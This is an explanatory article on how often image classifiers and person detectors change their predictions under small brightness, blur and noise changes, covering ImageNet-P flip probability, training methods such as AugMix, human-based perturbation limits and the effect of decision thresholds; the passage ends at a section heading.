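# How stable image models' predictions are under brightness, blur and noise, and how decision thresholds change the flip rate

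## How an image model reaches a decision, and what counts as a flip

An image model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and predicts what it shows. A classifier assigns the whole picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "fox". A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a class and a score. Phones use image models to sort photos, hospitals use them on scans, and driver-assistance systems use them to find people and vehicles on the road.

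A model's answer can change when the picture changes in a way that a person would hardly notice. For example, brightening a photograph by a tenth can change the answer from "cat" to "fox". Researchers call this a flip, and the flip rate is the share of compared picture pairs in which it happens. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) argued in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that flips are worth measuring because erratic predictions undermine users' trust. The flip rate is also easy to measure, since it compares the model's answers with each other and requires no correct answers. It depends both on how well the model copes with altered pictures and on how far its scores were from the point where the answer changes, which is sometimes a threshold that a person chose.

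### From pixels to scores

A picture reaches the model as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 in all. Engineers usually scale each of them to lie between 0 for black and 1 for full intensity. The network passes these numbers through its layers and ends with one raw number per class, the logit. Logits have no fixed range, so a function called softmax converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

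score of class j = exp(logit of j) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "fox" and 1.0 for "dog". Softmax turns these into scores of about 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03. The usual rule is to choose the class with the highest score, so the prediction is "cat". The margin is the difference between the two highest logits, here 0.8.

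If brightening the photograph changes the logits to 3.5, 3.6 and 1.0, "fox" wins with 0.51 against 0.46 for "cat". The cat logit falls by 0.5 and the fox logit rises by 0.4, and this combined shift of 0.9 is just enough to close the margin of 0.8. If the cat logit had started at 6.0, the same shift would not have changed the answer. Every flip under the highest-score rule happens because the change in the picture moves the logits enough to close the margin.

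When two classes have nearly equal scores, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can change the predicted label. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) starts from this observation. The scores can also change considerably without a flip. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) added noise to the inputs of vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. As the noise grew stronger, the margins kept shrinking, even for pictures whose answer never changed. A flip count misses any loss of margin that doesn't change the answer.

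### Scores against a threshold

Many systems make a yes/no decision, such as whether part of an image contains a person, instead of choosing among classes. They act when the score reaches a decision threshold. The margin is then the distance between the score and the threshold.

Suppose a little blur lowers a model's score for a person in a picture from 0.55 to 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the system reports the person in the sharp picture but not in the blurred one, so the decision flips. At 0.3 it reports the person in both pictures, and at 0.7 in neither, so the same change in score causes no flip.

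A system can also add a threshold to the highest-score rule, accepting the model's answer only if the top score reaches a fixed value. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers used this way. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the correct class scores 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The label stays correct, so accuracy does not change, but the system acts on the clean image's label and rejects the perturbed image's. Whether this pair counts as a flip depends on whether one compares labels or actions.

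Setting a threshold involves a trade-off between recall and the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of objects present that the system reports, and the false-positive rate is how often it reports something that is not there. Lowering the threshold can raise either one but never reduce it.

A model is well calibrated when its scores match how often its answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with a score of 0.8 are correct. Engineers can rescale a trained model's scores to improve calibration, which moves the scores relative to any fixed threshold.

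### Brightness, blur and noise as operations on pixels

In the formulas below, x is a pixel's value before the change and x′ is its value after. The function clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

A brightness change multiplies every pixel by the same factor a:

x′ = clip(a · x)

Multiplying every pixel by 1.1 makes an image 10% brighter; *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality* (2025) uses a factor of 1.2 as its example. Some researchers instead add a constant to every pixel, which turns black areas grey, whereas multiplication leaves them black. Changing the brightness imitates changes in daylight. Brightening can't always be undone, because values above 1 are clipped to 1. For example, pixels at 0.92 and 0.95 both become 1 when multiplied by 1.1. In an experiment in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*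 (2026), brightening small pictures of clothes changed almost 20% of a classifier's labels, while darkening them had little effect.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. For the pixel in column u and row v,

x′(u, v) = sum over i and j of K(i, j) · x(u − i, v − j)

where the weight K(i, j) is proportional to exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²) and the weights add up to 1. The number σ sets how far the averaging reaches. With σ = 0.5 and a grid of three by three pixels, each pixel keeps about 62% of its own value and takes the other 38% from its eight neighbours. This imitates a lens slightly out of focus. It is an approximation, and not the only one in use: *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) models defocus with a disk-shaped set of weights. A moving camera or subject smears the picture in one direction, and the traditional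 model for that, as *ELVIS* (2025) describes in its work on dark video, is a set of weights laid along a line.

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel:

x′ = clip(x + σ · n)

The noise n is drawn afresh each time from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It imitates sensor grain in low light. With σ = 0.01, it typically changes brightness by two or three steps on the usual 256-level scale. Because each draw produces a different picture, the prediction for the same photograph may flip on one draw and not on the next.

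Researchers apply these operations at very different strengths. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used brightness 1.1, blur with σ = 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.01. To check that these changes left the content intact, they showed a vision-language model 360 altered natural images and 60 untouched ones without labels, and it assigned all 420 to their original class. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, used brightness 1.3 and noise 0.02 as their "low" setting and went up to 2.5 and 0.10. The strongest settings are corruptions, meant to measure how much accuracy a model loses on badly degraded images.

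All these settings are chosen without reference to the model. In an adversarial change, by contrast, an attacker searches all alterations below a certain size for one that makes this particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe adversarial robustness as worst-case performance and robustness to common changes as average-case performance. Flip rates under fixed brightness, blur or noise belong to the average case. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand an attacker, who can pick the single worst alteration, which random noise would almost never produce.

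### Counting flips

A perturbation flips an image if the model's decision on the perturbed version differs from its decision on the original. The flip rate is the fraction of compared pairs in which this happens. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark around a version of this rate, measured over sequences of slightly changing frames.

The table gives flip rates, in percent, that Kalita and Singh measured. They took four convolutional networks already trained on a large photo collection, gave each a new last layer for the task, and averaged the rates over the four networks and three repetitions.

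| Change | CIFAR-10 (small photos, 32 × 32 pixels) | STL-10 (photos, 96 × 96) | Intel-Scene (landscapes and buildings, 150 × 150) | OCTMNIST (retinal scans, 28 × 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 21.9 |

The same noise flips fewer than 2 answers in 100 on one set of pictures and more than 20 in 100 on another. Part of the difference probably arises because the perturbation is applied before the picture is enlarged to 224 pixels, so half a pixel of blur on a 32-pixel photo spreads over several pixels in the network's input. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the pictures and settings used.

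None of these figures takes the correct answer into account. Including it gives four possible outcomes for each pair. The last column gives the results for each outcome from an experiment by Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*. They asked a small vision-language model 64 yes/no questions about images, first normally and then after shuffling the order of its internal image features. They changed those features rather than the pixels, but the outcomes are counted the same way.

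| Original | Changed version | Flip? | Effect on accuracy | Questions out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | none | 48 |
| right | wrong | yes | lowers it | 2 |
| wrong | right | yes | raises it | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | only if the two wrong answers differ | none | 12 |

The model got 50 of 64 questions right each time, an accuracy of 78.1%, although four answers had changed. Wei and colleagues call a change from right to wrong a harmful flip and a change from wrong to right a correction. The drop in accuracy equals harmful flips minus corrections. The flip rate equals harmful flips plus corrections, plus changes from one wrong answer to another. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so every flip is either harmful or a correction.

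Flips in opposite directions also cancel out at a larger scale. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that find a named button or field on a screenshot of a web page. Restyling the pages changed 698 of 4,680 outcomes (roughly 15%) between hit and miss, 378 for the worse and 320 for the better. The net loss of 58 is about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Zooming the pages out to 70% changed 726 outcomes, also roughly 15%, but 485 were losses and 241 were gains, so accuracy fell by about 5 points.

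A model's flip rate can be much larger than its change in accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models, one 90% accurate and the other 91%, classifying the same cases. They may disagree on as few as 1% of cases or, if their errors never coincide, as many as 19%. The same arithmetic applies to one model classifying two versions of each picture.

Published flip rates count different cells of the table. Saxena and colleagues use "flip rate" for harmful flips only. For one of their models, Molmo2-8B, the rate of harmful flips on a set of university-level questions with images was 2.50%, only 1.06 times the rate of corrections. Counting both directions would give nearly 5%, while the net loss of accuracy is between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues count changes from hit to miss or back, so they do not count a click that moves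 from one wrong place to another.

A classifier that gives the same answer to every picture has a flip rate of zero, however the pixels change. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) uses this case to explain why stability alone is not enough, since such a classifier has no predictive power. Its accuracy may still look respectable if one class is common. In the retinal scans, 47% of the training images are normal, so a program that always returned "normal" would be right on nearly half of them. It would be right on only a quarter of the test set, where the four classes are equally frequent. Similarly, a person detector that never reports anyone has a false-positive rate, flip rate and recall of zero.

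A model that answers "yes" for some pictures and "no" for others cannot be stable everywhere. If a picture that gets a "yes" is gradually faded into one that gets a "no", the answer has to change somewhere along the way, and a tiny alteration will flip the answer for pictures next to that point. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) contains a general form of this argument. A useful model can still have a measured flip rate of zero, which means that no test picture was close enough to such a point for the chosen perturbation to carry it across.

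Less extreme models can also be stable and often wrong. On the retinal scans, Kalita and Singh's four networks were right on only 62 to 65% of test images, yet they kept their answer in 91 to 93% of comparisons across six mild changes. Those stability figures are slightly too high because one of the changes, a two-degree rotation, left every one of these 28-pixel images unchanged and so could not have flipped any answers.

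## ImageNet-P: the benchmark that defined flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P to measure how often a classifier's prediction changes when the image changes slightly. They published it in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a set of badly degraded images for measuring loss of accuracy, though researchers dispute how well ImageNet-C predicts accuracy on real photographs. Both are built from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. Later papers adopted ImageNet-P's measure, the flip probability, sometimes with changes that make their results hard to compare.

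### From one picture to a sequence

ImageNet-P turns each of ImageNet's validation pictures, which classifiers do not see in training, into ten sequences of more than 30 frames. Each sequence applies one type of change:

- Gaussian noise and shot noise (the grain that arises because light arrives in discrete particles);
- motion blur and zoom blur (the smear from a camera rushing towards the object);
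- snow and brightness;
- translation (sliding the picture sideways), rotation, tilt (a slight change of viewpoint) and scale.

In eight of the ten sequences, every frame is a slightly altered copy of the frame before it. In the translation sequence, the picture moves from right to left one pixel at a time, and in the brightness sequence it gets lighter with each frame. The changes add up, so the last frame can look clearly different from the first.

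In the two noise sequences, the first frame is the clean picture and each later frame is that same picture with a fresh draw of faint noise, so frame 20 is no noisier than frame 2.

### Flip probability and the two reference frames

Take m sequences of n frames each, all with the same type of change, and write x(i, j) for frame j of sequence i. If f(x) is the class that the classifier gives to frame x, the flip probability is

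FP = 1 / (m · (n − 1)) × sum over i = 1…m and j = 2…n of [f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, j − 1))]

The square bracket is 1 if the two classes differ and 0 if they agree. A sequence of n frames has n − 1 neighbouring pairs, so FP is the share of those pairs in which the predicted class changes.

For the two types of noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean first frame:

FP(noise) = 1 / (m · (n − 1)) × sum over i = 1…m and j = 2…n of [f(x(i, j)) ≠ f(x(i, 1))]

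Their reason is that neighbouring noise frames are not related in time. Each frame adds separately drawn noise to the same clean picture.

The flip probability depends on which frame each prediction is compared with. Suppose a classifier labels the five frames of one sequence dog, dog, wolf, dog, dog, and gives the same label to all five frames of a second sequence. With m = 2 sequences of n = 5 frames, there are eight comparisons. Comparing each frame with the previous one gives two flips, dog to wolf and back, so the flip probability is 2/8, or 25%. Comparing each frame with the first gives one flip, at the wolf frame, so the flip probability is 1/8, or 12.5%.

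Comparing neighbours can also give a lower rate than comparing each frame with the first. If the labels in the first sequence are dog, dog, wolf, wolf, wolf, there is one flip between neighbours (1/8), but three frames differ from the first (3/8). Comparing neighbours counts a momentary slip twice but a lasting change only once. In a sequence of 31 frames, a classifier that stops recognising the dog at frame 5 and never recovers has one flip in 30 comparisons, or 3.3%. The flip probability for the eight gradual changes therefore measures how often the label changes between neighbouring frames, not how far one can brighten or rotate a picture before the classifier stops recognising the object. Kalita and Singh's flip rates compare each altered picture with its original, as ImageNet-P does only for noise.

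### Scaling against AlexNet

Some changes cause many more flips than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's flip probability for each change p by that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

flip rate for p = FP of the classifier for p / FP of AlexNet for p

The average of these ten ratios is ImageNet-P's mean flip rate. A value of 100% means that the classifier flips as often as AlexNet, and lower is better.

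The table shows the scaling for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that researchers often use for comparison. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Change | AlexNet: flips per 100 comparisons | ResNet-50: flip rate, % of AlexNet's | ResNet-50: flips per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65 | 59 | 14.0 |
| Shot noise | 30.06 | 58 | 17.4 |
| Motion blur | 9.30 | 64 | 6.0 |
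| Zoom blur | 5.94 | 72 | 4.3 |
| Snow | 11.93 | 63 | 7.5 |
| Brightness | 4.89 | 62 | 3.0 |
| Translation | 11.01 | 44 | 4.8 |
| Rotation | 13.10 | 52 | 6.8 |
| Tilt | 7.05 | 57 | 4.0 |
| Scale | 23.53 | 48 | 11.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 58.0 | 7.9 |

ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58.0% is relative to AlexNet's flip rate, not the share of its answers that change. ResNet-50 changes its answer in about 8 of 100 comparisons, while AlexNet does so in 14.

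Scaling also gives every type of change the same weight. Halving AlexNet's flips under zoom blur, from about 6 to 3 in 100, lowers the mean flip rate as much as halving them under shot noise, from 30 to 15. Whether equal weights are sensible depends on which changes a system will meet. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to perturbations as an average over changes weighted by their real-world frequency, but the benchmark's equal weights are a convention and aren't based on measurements of how often each change occurs.

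For programs that show the user several guesses, the benchmark also has the top-5 distance, which compares the five highest-ranked classes in two frames. It adds up how many places each class has moved, and stops counting once a class has left the list. Identical lists have a distance of 0, swapping the first two classes gives 2, and reversing the whole list gives 12. As with flips, the benchmark divides the result by AlexNet's and averages over the ten types of change to get the mean top-5 distance.

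### What the first tests showed

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that are now old, but the results show why they considered the problem serious. As an image gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its prediction in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. Each sequence had 31 frames, so the label changed between four and five times per sequence on average.

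Predictions flipped less often in larger networks of the same design. The mean flip rate was 52.4% for ResNeXt-50 and 43.2% for the larger ResNeXt-101. The larger network also made fewer errors on ordinary images (21.0%, compared with 22.9%).

Models that made fewer errors on the degraded images of ImageNet-C did not always flip less on ImageNet-P. VGG-19, an older design, had a higher error than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (88.9 against 84.7, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100) but a lower mean flip rate on ImageNet-P (66.9% against 72.8%).

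Adding batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values passing through a network's layers, to VGG-19 cut its error on ImageNet-C from 88.9 to 81.6. The network's first choice also became slightly steadier under perturbations, with the mean flip rate falling from 66.9% to 65.1%. Flips became rarer under Gaussian noise (from 75% to 67% of AlexNet's rate) but more frequent under translation (from 41% to 45%). The order of the network's five best guesses became less steady, and the mean top-5 distance rose from 78.6% to 80.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that batch normalisation made the network less robust to perturbations, but this is true only of the mean top-5 distance.

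The most surprising result came from adversarial logit pairing, a training method meant to protect networks against deliberately harmful changes. Attackers soon found a way round it, but when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network that its makers had trained this way on a smaller version of ImageNet, it flipped 41% less often under common changes such as noise and blur than the same network without the method.

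### Later models

Several later training methods lowered the mean flip rate by teaching networks to give the same answer to different versions of a picture. An early one is AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, applied to ResNet-50. It works in three steps:

1. The program makes three altered copies of a training picture, each by one to three random operations such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels.
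2. It blends the three copies with random weights, then blends the result with the original picture, so that the content stays recognisable. It does all this twice, which gives two mixed pictures.
3. It trains the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar scores to the original and both mixed pictures.

The quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = usual classification loss on the original + λ · JS

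where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three lists of scores lie from their average. It is zero when all three are identical. The number λ sets how much this counts.

AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4% of AlexNet's, and its error on ordinary pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%. ImageNet-P's rules discourage training on the benchmark's own types of change. Hendrycks and colleagues removed brightness, contrast, noise and blur from AugMix's training operations but kept rotation and translation, which are two of the benchmark's ten changes. The gain was not concentrated in the geometric changes, however. The flip rate fell from about 51% to 31% on average over the four of them (translation, rotation, tilt and scale), and by a third, from 62% to 41%, over the other six. The largest single drop was for motion blur, from 62% to 30%, although the network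 had never trained on blurred pictures.

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, went much further with far more data. They trained one network, the teacher, on ImageNet and used it to label 300 million more photographs. A student network of equal or larger size then learned to reproduce those labels from distorted versions of the photographs, with random parts of the student switched off during training. The student then became the teacher for the next round. The aim resembles that of AugMix, since the student must give a distorted picture the answer that the teacher gave to the clean one.

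The mean flip rate fell from 27.8% for the best earlier model to 12.2%. Part of the drop comes from picture size, because the earlier model was tested at 224 by 224 pixels and the new one at 299 by 299. At 224 by 224, the new model scored 14.2%. It was also very large, but the network's size does not explain the gain. Without the teacher and student training, the same network scored 27.2% at the smaller picture size and 23.7% at the larger one. Some of the remaining gain may again come from practice. The student's training pictures were distorted with a list of operations that included brightness, which Hendrycks and colleagues had removed from the list because it overlapped with the tests.

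Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) compared many newer networks in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* and found none with a mean flip rate as low as 12.2%. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Measured by | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures (%) | Mean flip rate (% of AlexNet's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Hendrycks and Dietterich | 56.5 | 100 |
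| ResNet-50 | Hendrycks and Dietterich | 76.1 | 58.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Hendrycks and Dietterich | 79.0 | 43.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | Hendrycks and colleagues | 77.6 | 37.4 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Xie and colleagues | 85.5 | 23.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2 with teacher and student training | Xie and colleagues | 88.4 | 12.2 |
| ResNet-50, a more accurate version | Wang and colleagues (survey) | 80.1 | 48.1 |
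| VOLO-D5 | Wang and colleagues (survey) | 86.1 | 19.5 |
| BEiTv2-L | Wang and colleagues (survey) | 87.4 | 14.5 |

The best of these models flip about an eighth as often as AlexNet. If the improvement is similar for all ten types of change, they flip in roughly 2 of every 100 comparisons, compared with 14 for AlexNet. The ResNet-50 in the survey is four percentage points more accurate than the one from 2019 and flips less, so a network's design alone does not determine its flip rate.

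Larger networks are not always more stable. In Wang and colleagues' survey, a network with 937 million parameters had a mean flip rate of 51.4%, while one from the same family with only 26 million parameters, trained using a larger teacher network, scored 33.4%. They also warn that some of the strongest models were trained on pictures from the internet, which may include the test pictures or similar distortions. If so, these models' good scores might partly reflect memorization.

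The survey labels its column "mFP", for mean flip probability, but the values are scaled against AlexNet, which makes them mean flip rates. Hendrycks and colleagues use "mFP" for unscaled probabilities. A reader who took the survey's values as unscaled would conclude that BEiTv2-L's prediction changes in 14.5% of comparisons, about seven times the real figure.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula for flip probability doesn't use the correct answer, so one has to read flip probability together with accuracy. An experiment on CIFAR-10-P, a version of the benchmark with small images in ten classes, shows why. Hendrycks and colleagues compared ordinary training with AugMix and with adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an algorithm has altered to mislead it. The flip probabilities here are unscaled, and all values are averages over four networks.

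| Training method | Flip probability on CIFAR-10-P (%) | Error on ordinary pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Adversarial | 2.2 | 17.3 |
| AugMix | 1.6 | 5.1 |

Adversarial training halved the flip probability but tripled the error rate, so it looks better than ordinary training if flip probability is the only measure. AugMix had a lower flip probability than either, without the loss of accuracy.

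ImageNet-P also has no decision threshold. The classifier must always choose one of 1,000 classes, however low its highest score, so the benchmark misses cases where the label stays the same but the score drops below the point at which a system would act. It also counts changes that may not matter. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a change from one terrier to another counts as a full flip even if the user only wants to know whether there is a dog.

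Hendrycks and Dietterich left the scores out on purpose, because models differ in calibration and a drop of 0.1 in the score may mean a lot for one model and little for another. The survey by Wang and colleagues supports this concern. Of the 24 networks they tested that were trained only on ImageNet, VOLO-D5 had the lowest mean flip rate but also the worst calibrated scores on the degraded pictures of ImageNet-C, with a calibration error 2.3 times AlexNet's. Comparing scores across these networks would therefore mix up stability and calibration. The drawback of leaving scores out is that a narrow flip, from 0.51 against 0.49 to the reverse, counts the same as a jump from near certainty in one class to near certainty in another.

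Flip probability also depends on the chosen step size. Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a harder version that compares each frame with the one two places ahead. They also offer sequences with stronger noise. Both settings make flips more likely for the same classifier.

### How much the choice of change matters

A small study shows how much the result can depend on which image changes one picks. In *A Novel Fractional-Order Accelerated Gradient Descent Method for Nonlinear Optimization*, Shaw, Ansary and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny network to tell whether a person in a picture was bending, lying, sitting or standing. The network had a single hidden layer of 12 units, and its input was a grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels that a statistical method had reduced to 30 numbers.

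Each test picture was altered in six ways, at a random strength within a fixed range, and the network's answer was compared with its answer for the original. The table gives the network's flip rates after training with Adam, a standard method, and after training with the paper's new method.

| Change | Range | Flip rate with Adam (%) | Flip rate with the new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | radius 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
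| Contrast | factor 0.85 to 1.15 | 9 | 5 |
| Noise | σ from 0.01 to 0.03 | 11 | 5 |
| Brightness | factor 0.85 to 1.15 | 29 | 16 |
| Rotation | up to 7 degrees either way | 53 | 29 |
| Shift | up to 4 pixels in each direction | 60 | 52 |

The same network almost never changes its answers under blur but changes most of them under a small shift. With Adam, the average flip rate over all six image changes is 27%, or 12% without rotation and shift. Blur probably has so little effect because the 30 numbers mainly describe large patterns in the picture, which a slight blur leaves almost intact, whereas a shift moves all of them.

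These results do not carry over to other networks. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, blur caused more flips than brightness on all four sets of pictures, but in the posture study, brightness flipped hundreds of times as many answers as blur. How mild a type of change is depends on the network, the set of pictures and the range of the change.

The flip rate also depends on the class of the picture. With Adam, a shift changed the answer for 88% of pictures of standing people but only 34% of pictures of people lying down, so a test set with more standing people would have given a higher flip rate.

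Shaw and colleagues conclude that their method makes the network more stable, which is true for five of the six changes. For blur, the difference is about two pictures, too few to be meaningful. The network was also not very accurate, classifying 68% of the test pictures correctly after training with the new method. The study is useful here for showing how much flip rates can vary, but it provides little evidence about the stability of a modern classifier.

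### Letting people set the limits

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that human decisions should determine how large a change to test. Under their rule, a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's either. This allows much larger changes than those between neighbouring frames in ImageNet-P, including some that are plainly visible.

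They first needed a common measure of how strongly a change affects a picture. The settings of the change will not do, because the same setting has different effects on different pictures: brightening helps in a dark scene and hides objects in one that is already bright. They therefore use two existing measures of picture quality, one for whether a change is visible at all and one, called visual information fidelity (VIF), for how much of the original's visual information survives. The visual change is

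Δ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture; otherwise Δ = 1 − VIF

so that 0 means no visible damage and values near 1 mean that very little of the original information is left.

To find out how much change people tolerate, Hu and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 participants on an online work platform. Participants saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern that cut short further visual processing, and then chose between "car" and "not car". No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each of eight types of change. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers.

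The researchers then sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the point at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. They did this twice, once for accuracy and once for agreement with the answer for the original picture. The limits for ImageNet pictures were:

| Change | Limit for accuracy (Δ) | Limit for unchanged answers (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
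| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People recognised cars through heavy blur and noise. When the contrast changed, their answers began to change at 0.28, but their accuracy did not fall until 0.77. Presumably wrong answers that became right offset right answers that became wrong, as in the paired results for models.

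For this reason Hu and colleagues set two separate requirements. Correctness-preservation demands that a model's accuracy on altered pictures within the human limit be at least as high as on the originals, and checking it requires correct labels. Prediction-preservation concerns flips and needs no labels:

share of unchanged answers for pairs with Δ up to the human limit ≥ share of unchanged answers for pairs with very small Δ

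"Very small" means the 5% of pairs with the least visual change. A model can meet the requirement and still flip, as long as it flips no more often across the whole range of changes that people tolerate than it does on pictures that have hardly changed.

The study tested 13 image classifiers, some on ImageNet and some on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, and none met either requirement with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training kept 94.5% of its answers across the range of brightness changes that people tolerate, compared with 99.8% for barely changed pictures. A network trained with AugMix kept 95.8%, compared with 99.9%.

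The ImageNet failures are much less informative. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy, and its share of unchanged answers fell by only 0.1 points. It failed because passing requires confidence that there is no loss at all. Even a model with equal results on barely and strongly altered pictures would fail, since measurement uncertainty counts against it. ResNet-50 kept 99.6% of its answers on barely altered pictures, and with the same uncertainty it would have had to keep more than 100% across the wider range to pass. Several other models did slightly better on strongly altered pictures than on barely altered ones and still failed.

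The same model can rank high on one of the two requirements and low on the other, so measuring accuracy alone can miss unstable answers. Under JPEG compression, one of the seven CIFAR-10 networks ranked second for preserving accuracy but last for preserving its answers. Its accuracy fell by 2.8 points, and its share of unchanged answers fell by 6.3.

The limits depend on the task and the pictures. For frost, people's limit for accuracy was 0.84 on ImageNet pictures but 0.61 on the blurrier CIFAR-10 ones, so an engineer cannot apply a limit from one kind of camera to another. All of the limits come from people judging at a glance whether a picture showed a car, and Hu and colleagues did not test harder tasks such as finding every pedestrian in a street. They also sampled the settings of each change uniformly, and point out that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. An engineer can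 use human judgement to decide how far a test should go, but still has to find out how often each change will occur where the system is used.

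## A person detector with a movable threshold

Unlike ImageNet-P, a person detector has a decision threshold, which engineers can move without retraining the model. Moving it changes the flip rate, so the same detector can make steady predictions at one threshold and erratic ones at another, even though its score for each picture stays the same.

### When a yes/no decision flips

Suppose a detector gives each picture a single score, that of the box most likely to contain a person. Let s be the score of the original picture, s′ its score after a change such as darkening, and t the threshold. The system reports a person if the score is at least t, so

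flip if min(s, s′) < t ≤ max(s, s′)

The decision flips exactly when the threshold lies between the two scores.

This makes it possible to estimate the flip rate from the clean scores. Let δ be the change in score, s′ − s. If δ is negative, the pictures that flip are those that scored at or just above the threshold, by less than the size of δ. If δ is positive, they are those that scored just below it. When δ is small, the share of pictures in that narrow strip is roughly the density of clean scores at the threshold, p(t), times the width of the strip. The density is the share of pictures per unit of score. Averaging over all changes gives

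flip rate at t ≈ p(t) × average size of δ

The estimate assumes that the density is about the same across the whole strip and that changes in the score do not depend on the score itself. Real changes often do. Many yes/no models compute the score from a single logit as 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)), a curve that flattens as the score nears 0 or 1. Lowering the logit by 0.2 takes a score of 0.50 to 0.45, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.94. The exact rule holds whether or not the changes depend on the score.

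### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector scores 1,000 pictures, 200 of which contain a person. Darkening lowers every score by 0.05. Noise raises or lowers each score by 0.05 with equal chance. The table shows how many pictures have clean scores close to each of three possible thresholds, and the resulting flip rates.

| Threshold | Pictures up to 0.05 below | Pictures up to 0.05 above | Flip rate, darkening | Flip rate, noise |
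|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 36 | 60 | 6.0% | 4.8% |

Darkening flips only the pictures just above the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flips 12 of the 1,000. Noise flips about half of those 12 and half of the 10 just below the threshold, for a total of about 11. The density estimate gives the same result for noise. The 22 pictures lie in a strip 0.1 wide, so the density is 0.22, and 0.22 × 0.05 is 1.1%. For darkening at a threshold of 0.9, the estimate of 4.8% is too low because many more pictures are just above 0.9 than just below it.

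Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the flip rate under darkening by five, with the same model and the same pictures.

At a threshold of 0.5, darkening and noise have almost equal flip rates but very different effects on recall. All 12 flips under darkening go from "person" to "no person". If 9 of those 12 pictures contain a person, the system misses nine more of the 200 people, and recall falls by 4.5 percentage points. Under noise, the system misses only about half of those nine, and it also detects some people who scored just below the threshold before. If 6 of the 10 pictures just below the threshold contain a person, the system loses 4.5 people and gains three on average, so recall falls by only about 0.75 points. A flip rate is therefore much more useful with separate counts of "person" reports lost and gained.

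The 800 pictures without people also lower the overall flip rate. Darkening flips the prediction for 9 (4.5%) of the 200 pictures with a person and 3 (0.4%) of the 800 without. Adding 9,000 more empty pictures, all with scores close to zero, would bring the overall rate down to 0.12%, although the detector would still lose the same nine people. A camera facing an empty yard or a quiet road records mostly empty pictures, so anyone who tests such a system should compute the flip rate separately for pictures with and without people.

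A detector that never reports anyone has a flip rate of zero, and so does one with a threshold of 0, which reports a person in every picture.

### A curve over thresholds

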